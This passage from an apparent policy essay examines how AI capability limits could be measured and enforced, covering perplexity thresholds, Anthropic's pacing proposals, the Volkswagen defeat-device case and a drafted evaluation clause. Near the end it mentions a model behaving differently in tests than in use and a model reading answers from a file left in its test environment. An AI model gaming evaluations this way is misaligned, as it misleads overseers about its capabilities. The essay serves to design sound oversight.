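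The plan therefore needs two governing tests, one for reaching the limit and one for being allowed past it. The second is much less developed. Pachocki's only example of a sufficient advance is a successor to the tools that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. According to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), his proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Altman called the plan a "high-level idea" and said "the details will matter a lot", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

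A few hours before OpenAI's statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". He relies on legislation and inspectors more than on any one measurement. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists his five principles for a law covering the most advanced developers:

- They would have to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as when they release it.
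- A government body or an approved third party would test and audit models, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release.
- Independent evaluators would get nearly the same access as employees.
- After a large jump in capability, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one.
- Models at a given level of capability would have to meet matching safety and security standards.

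A waiting period is easier to check than a perplexity score, since an inspector with access to the company's records can count days. But the fourth and fifth principles still require someone to decide what counts as a large jump or a given level. Thezvi complains that Anthropic prefers capability evaluations but hasn't named an alternative to perplexity. The two companies' proposals could be combined by making a fall in perplexity one of the triggers for Amodei's waiting period.

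Anthropic also acted on its own, postponing pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and beginning a trial of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to research more capable ones. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts. Its author still believes the delay happened, because Anthropic had mentioned one in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. This gives investors some assurance, but a rival deciding whether to slow down too would want to know what is running in Anthropic's data centres.

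In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Thezvi supports Amodei's principles but doubts that they would restrain an unwilling company, which could write a risk report that meets the rules and reveals little. He adds that evaluators already working inside AI companies have not received the full access they were promised, because the companies are protecting trade secrets.

### The first comparison between two companies

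Microsoft responded to Pachocki's proposal by running its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text, with OpenAI's permission. It reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures are comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called Microsoft's access to the text a special case.

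This is a small step towards an experiment like the one in 1988, but Microsoft measured its own model, and the two companies are close partners. The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, notes that outsiders therefore can't verify the scores. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of how the company measured it. Thezvi doubts this but reports that OpenAI admits it has little test text.

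Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed perplexity as a natural basis for limits and hoped that other companies would publish their scores. Anthropic may have had a legal reason to wait, since it had just listed its shares and, as thezvi notes, securities rules restricted what it could say until 14 December.

### What a protocol would have to fix

Most developers use their own tokenizers, which is enough to make their scores incomparable. Suppose two models predict a 400,000-byte text equally well, and the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 80,000 in both cases. If one tokenizer cuts the text into 100,000 tokens and the other into 90,000, the models score 0.80 and 0.89. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte, which divides by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens:

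bits per byte = 80,000 ÷ (400,000 × ln 2) ≈ 0.29

Both models then get the same score.

Choosing the text would be harder. A model trained on little code would score badly on a sample of OpenAI's code, and so would appear further from the limit than it was. A mixture of code, scientific papers and ordinary prose in several languages would be fairer, but the developers would have to agree on the proportions. They would also have to agree on how much preceding text to give a model before each prediction, because models usually predict better with more context.

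A developer close to the limit would also want its model to look weak, and could easily make it look that way. If the software serving the model diverted 4% of the probability to random tokens, a log-perplexity of 0.76 would rise to about 0.80, but the underlying model would be just as capable. Nuclear testers could similarly muffle seismic waves by exploding a bomb in a large cavity, but this was impractical for an explosion as large as 150 kilotons.

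An inspector would therefore need to test the model itself, not a version the developer had prepared for the test. Developers guard their models' weights closely, and whoever owns the test text will not want to hand it over either. One solution would be a computer that neither side controls alone, which runs the model on the text and releases only the score. The inspector would also have to examine training records to check that this model was the most capable one the company had. No instrument can detect an unannounced training run and measure the model's perplexity in the way that a seismometer can detect a large unannounced explosion.

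The developers could calibrate their methods before they trusted one another with secret models, by each measuring the same few publicly available models and publishing the results. If the scores differed, the companies could look for the cause and use the remaining scatter to decide how wide a guard band the limit needed. The width matters because a limit of 0.70 would be only 0.06 below the score at which Pachocki saw his model begin to solve open mathematics problems.

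The protocol would still have to account for training that comes after a model learns to predict text, including training in reasoning. One option is to let a second test put a model over the limit even when its perplexity is too high to cross it. OpenAI's phrase "alongside other evaluations" leaves room for this, but developers would then have to agree on the test harness, the number of attempts and the scoring. Using a single number was supposed to avoid the need for such agreements. OpenAI accepts that interpreting shared standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". The protocol would have to specify whose judgment counts, since each developer would otherwise apply its own.

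## Should passing the agreed test protect a developer when later evidence shows danger?

A developer that agrees to a threshold and passes the agreed test will want to treat the matter as closed. Suppose that two months after release, an outsider gets the model to do exactly what the test should have detected. If only the agreed test counts, the developer doesn't have to do anything. If any later evidence counts, passing gave the developer little protection. A workable compromise is to protect the developer from punishment for having relied on the pass, but still require it to add safeguards once someone demonstrates the danger.

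### The case for an exclusive test

A developer can obey a limit only if it knows what counts as crossing it. Chrysler avoided a recall because the seat belt standard didn't specify where to place the test block. If one test alone decides compliance, a developer knows exactly what it must pass and can run the test privately before the official run.

Protecting a pass also lets the developer plan. A hospital that builds its records system on a model needs to know that the model will still be on sale next year, and a developer that could lose its pass at any time can't promise that.

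An exclusive test ends disputes, which is why oil traders accept certificates that may be wrong. It also stops both sides from looking for a tester who will give them the answer they want. If ten honest laboratories test a model that is below the threshold, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly placing it above, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. A campaign group could publicise only that result. A developer with a dangerous model could likewise publicise only a result that wrongly placed it below the threshold.

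These are good reasons to name one test in advance, but most of them don't justify ignoring later evidence. Lack of notice makes it unfair to fine a developer for what it did last month, but not to require safeguards next month, when the developer has seen the evidence. The planning argument is harder to answer, because customers lose something when a developer restricts a model. But someone has to bear the risk that the test missed a danger, and the developer can do more than the public to reduce that risk.

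### Diesels that passed in the laboratory

Anyone who knows exactly how a test works can design a product that does well only in the test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars.

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, measured emissions from three diesel cars on Californian roads with portable equipment. The cars had to meet an American standard that limited nitrogen oxides (NOx) to 0.043 grams per kilometre over FTP-75, a laboratory cycle in which a car runs on rollers at prescribed speeds. Two of the cars also went through this cycle at the state regulator's laboratory. The researchers called the cars A, B and C, and WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies A and B as Volkswagens.

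| NOx, grams per kilometre (limit 0.043) | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory cycle | 0.022 | 0.016 | no result |
| Highway | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Los Angeles streets | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Mountain road | 1.51 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| San Diego streets | 1.48 | 0.68 | no result |
| San Francisco streets | no result | 0.82 | 0.05 |

Both Volkswagens passed easily in the laboratory. On the road, car A emitted about 15 to 35 times the limit and car B about 5 to 20 times. When the researchers ran the portable equipment alongside the laboratory's instruments on car B, the readings were 0.015 and 0.018 respectively, so the equipment didn't cause the gap. Hard driving explains some of it, since even car C emitted about ten times the limit on the mountain road. But hard driving can't explain why car A emitted 23 times the limit on Los Angeles streets where car C was only slightly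 over.

The figures did not prove that anyone had cheated. Thompson and colleagues suggested that car B's catalyst might be too small, or that its maker was economising on the fluid the catalyst uses, and they warned against generalising from three cars. The figures did not prove a breach of the limit either, because the limit applied to the laboratory cycle. Carder, one of the researchers, told West Virginia University (2017) that an "absolute comparison" between road and laboratory was impossible because the United States had no standards for testing such vehicles in use. If only the laboratory test had counted, Volkswagen would have been safe. Even EPA's credible evidence rule for factories would not have changed that, because under that rule other evidence counts only if it bears on what the result of the named test would have been, and the cars passed that test.

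EPA could act because American law separately bans defeat devices. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition of defeat devices* (2013) lets the agency look for one under any driving conditions "that may reasonably be expected" in normal use. Once EPA selects a design for investigation, the manufacturer has to show that it doesn't unnecessarily weaken emission control outside the test, according to the text on FindLaw. The ban makes a pass conditional on the car working in much the same way on the road, without setting a second emission limit.

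On 18 September 2015, EPA accused Volkswagen of breaking the ban on defeat devices. EPA's *Volkswagen Violations* explains that the cars' software detected emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. A week after the accusation, EPA announced that it would screen cars for defeat devices from then on. By 2020, the affair had cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion in fines, recalls and settlements, according to NewsChain's *VW refused permission to appeal against High Court ‘defeat devices’ ruling*.

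The study that raised concerns about Volkswagen was cheap. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the award at about $69,387 and report that the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, requested the study. Under an exclusive test, such a study could have embarrassed Volkswagen but not forced it to change anything. Europe was close to having an exclusive test at the time. ICCT (2015) found that only some EU member states checked cars already in use, and that these checks had no legal consequences.

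### Must someone have meant to cheat?

In England, Mr Justice Waksman ruled in 2020 that Volkswagen's software was a defeat device and called it "a fundamental subversion of the test". The conduct of other manufacturers was less clear-cut. The ICCT reports that tests after 2015 showed diesels from nearly all manufacturers meeting the limits in the laboratory but emitting far more on the road. Many European manufacturers had set their cars to reduce emission control under some conditions, and argued that this protected the engine.

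A car might weaken its emission control whenever the air is below 15°C. If the laboratory is always warmer than that, the car passes every test and pollutes all winter, even though its software never checks whether it is being tested. Whether this counts as a defeat device depends on the definition.

In July 2026 the English High Court adopted a narrow definition of a defeat device in a case brought by about 1.6 million claimants. According to Fountain Court Chambers' *Judgment handed down in the Pan-NOx Emissions litigation* (2026), such a device must detect a regulatory test and have the purpose of making emission control work better in the test than on the road. Solicitors Journal's *High Court ruling leaves car owners uncertain* reports that Lady Justice Cockerill found unlawful devices in three of the models examined and declined to follow several rulings of the EU's top court. She accepted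 that if her definition was wrong, most of the 20 sample cars would contain unlawful devices. She later refused permission to appeal, according to Reuters' *Un tribunal britannique refuse d'autoriser l'appel dans les procès*, so the claimants have to ask the Court of Appeal directly.

A narrow definition of cheating is fair for deciding whether a manufacturer cheated, but it is a poor way to decide whether a car pollutes too much, because the pollution does the same harm whatever the manufacturer intended. If cheating is the only ground for overturning the agreed test's result, a harm that the test never covered will go uncorrected unless someone can prove intent.

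### Europe's road test

The EU responded mainly by adding a second test. Since September 2017, new types of car have had to pass on ordinary roads as well as in the laboratory. A manufacturer can't easily tune a car to a route and traffic it doesn't know in advance.

Regulators then had to decide how closely the road result should match the laboratory limit, which for diesels was 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. The European Commission multiplied that limit by a "conformity factor":

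| Stage | Conformity factor | Highest NOx that passes on the road (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 2.1 | 168 |
| Second step, as first adopted | 1.5 | 120 |
| Second step, as revised in 2018 | 1.43 | 114 |
| Euro 6e, from September 2023 | 1.10 | 88 |

According to the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016), the first factor gave manufacturers time to adapt, and the second allowed for the extra uncertainty of portable equipment. The second factor was therefore a guard band that favoured the party under test.

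Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued to annul the factors and won in December 2018. The General Court of the European Union's *Press Release No 198/18* (2018) explains that legislators had set the 80 mg limit and required cars to meet it in real driving, so the Commission had no power to relax it. The court added that even if technical constraints justified some adjustment, a gap this large made it impossible to know whether a car met the standard.

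In January 2022 the EU's higher court, the Court of Justice, overturned the cities' victory. It dismissed their claims because the regulation did not directly concern them, so it did not decide whether the factors were lawful. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 2/22* (2022), cities could still restrict traffic to reduce pollution, even for cars that had passed. Regulators later cut the allowance so that it covers only instrument error under the Euro 6e rules, described in DieselNet's *EU TCMV approves Euro 6e amendments*.

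The General Court was right about the measurement problem, even though its ruling was overturned. A 10% allowance can plausibly represent instrument error, but one of 110% is a second, looser limit, and people could have debated it more honestly if they had called it that.

### Why later evidence should count in one direction

A European car must pass both a laboratory test and a road test, so a good road result can't make up for a laboratory failure. The same principle can apply to later evidence about an AI model. Under a one-way rule, later evidence can put a model over the threshold, but only a documented error in the earlier evidence can bring it back under.

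A model's success on a test proves more than its failure, because one genuine demonstration shows that the model has a capability, but testers can't try every prompt, tool and harness that might bring it out.

Suppose testers find a capability 60% of the time when a model has it, and wrongly report it 2% of the time when the model does not. Before any testing, the odds are even. One test then finds the capability and another doesn't. The probability that the model has it is:

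(0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 92%

The numerator is the chance that one test finds the capability and one misses it, if the capability is there. The second part of the denominator is the chance that one test falsely reports the capability and one correctly finds nothing, if the capability is absent. The order of the tests makes no difference. A failure to find the capability after an earlier success barely lowers the probability that it is there, but discovering that the success was fake would lower it drastically.

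Fuel testing is different because a laboratory is about as likely to read too high as too low. If both kinds of error happen 10% of the time, one pass and one fail leave the odds where they started:

(0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 50%

Averaging two results makes sense when false reports of danger are about as common as misses. The case for a one-way rule, under which later evidence of danger overturns a pass, therefore depends on false reports being much rarer than misses. That is plausible when the evidence is a working attack on a test network, but not when it is a higher score on a quiz whose answers the model may have seen in training. A higher quiz score should therefore not be enough to overturn a pass.

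### Objections to the one-way rule

The rule could produce too many false alarms if outsiders may repeat a noisy test until the model reaches the trigger. In the earlier example, a model with a true success rate of 40% reached a trigger of 10 successes in 20 attempts 24% of the time. Over five such tests, it would do so at least once 75% of the time. Pooling attempts made by the same method solves this problem. If all 100 attempts are counted together with a trigger of 50, the chance of reaching it falls to about 3%. Pooling later tests can't help a developer whose first official result was unlucky, so the official test needs plenty of attempts.

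A developer that has passed the test also has a motive not to look for further evidence of danger, because anything more it learns can only cost it money. A rule can weaken this motive by punishing developers that conceal danger but not those that find and report it, and by giving outsiders enough access to run their own tests. It can't remove the motive, because a duty to report results doesn't require anyone to run new experiments. An independent evaluator should therefore be able to test again without the developer's permission.

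The remaining worry is that a hostile tester, such as a rival, might fake a result or train a model so heavily on a dangerous task that the skill comes mostly from the training. The parties can require an independent evaluator to reproduce any demonstration, and limit the tools, computing and further training that a tester may use. The submitter's motives then matter very little. Volkswagen had no reason to trust the people investigating its cars, but Thompson and colleagues had checked their equipment against the regulator's laboratory, looked for engine faults and alternated drivers.

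### A model clause

The following draft is for a developer whose threshold is a true success rate of 50% on a set of dangerous tasks. It uses the cautious trigger of 43 successes in 100 attempts from the earlier example. The schedules are attachments that the parties complete before testing.

1. A model is over the threshold if a user with no more than the tools, computing and further training in Schedule A can get it to succeed in at least half of its attempts at the tasks in Schedule B.
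2. Before release, the Evaluator gives the exact release version 100 attempts, using the harness, settings and marking rules in Schedule C. The model counts as over the threshold if 43 or more attempts succeed. Otherwise it passes, subject to clause 4.
3. The Developer owes no penalty for relying on a pass, unless it withheld relevant evidence or caused the model to perform differently in tests than in use.
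4. Anyone may submit evidence that a model is over the threshold, and the Evaluator may test the model at any time in conditions of ordinary use. The Evaluator checks any new method with 100 fresh attempts, within the limits of Schedule A. If at least half of all the Evaluator's attempts by that method succeed, the Developer must apply the safeguards from that day.
5. A model returns below the threshold only if the Referee finds a documented error that could have put it over, the Evaluator repeats the test correctly and the model passes, and no other result still puts it over. A lower score is not in itself an error.
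6. A pass is void if the Evaluator departed from Schedule C in a way that could have affected the result. If a departure produced a result over the threshold, the safeguards apply while the Evaluator checks that result under clause 4.
7. A modified model keeps its earlier status until the Evaluator has tested it, using every method that put the earlier version over.

Clause 3 contains a small defeat-device ban, and it deals only with penalties. Clause 4 applies regardless of intent, so it also covers a model that learned to behave differently in tests without its developer wanting it to.

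### Three cases

**A later test finds more capability.** Suppose a model succeeds in 36 of 100 attempts, passes, and goes on sale. Six weeks later, a university team builds a better harness and gets 61 successes. The Evaluator repeats the work within the agreed limits and gets 57. The developer has to apply the safeguards from that day but owes no penalty for the previous six weeks. If its own staff had obtained a similar result before release and not disclosed it, the developer would have no protection from penalties.

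**A later test gives a lower score.** Another model succeeds in 47 attempts and counts as over the threshold. The developer hires a second laboratory, which uses its own harness and records 31 successes. The model still counts as over the threshold, because the second harness may be worse at drawing out the skill.

Suppose the laboratory also discovers that in nine of the 47 successes, the model read the answer from a file left in the test environment. This is a documented error that could have changed the outcome, since 38 successes would have been a pass. The Evaluator removes the file and reruns all 100 attempts instead of just subtracting nine, because nobody knows whether the model could have solved those tasks without the file. If the model now succeeds in 40, it is below the threshold again.

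The clause is harsh on a developer that was merely unlucky. A model with a true success rate of 40% will score 47 or more about 9% of the time, with no error to find. FDA allows drug companies an exception for an unexplained failure after a full investigation, and the parties could add a similar one. But they would have to define a full investigation tightly, or any developer with a bad result could claim to have done one.

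Schedule C names a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between steps, but the Evaluator uses one that discards it. The model succeeds in 38 attempts. The pass is void, as in *Veba*, and the developer has to wait for a proper test even though the Evaluator made the mistake.

Suppose the wrong harness was more powerful than the named one, because it included a search tool, and the model succeeded in 55 attempts. Under a contract like the one in *Veba*, this result would also be void. Under the model clause, the safeguards apply while the Evaluator checks whether Schedule A allows users to have such a tool. If it does, and fresh attempts confirm the result, the model is over the threshold, because a customer could do the same. If Schedule A doesn't allow the tool, the result doesn't count and the Evaluator runs the proper test.

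The developer could rightly complain that the Evaluator's mistakes now hurt it in both directions, but the two mistakes affect the evidence differently. Although a weak harness can hide a skill the model has, a stronger one can make the model appear to have a skill it lacks only by supplying the answers or doing the work itself, and the Evaluator can check for both.
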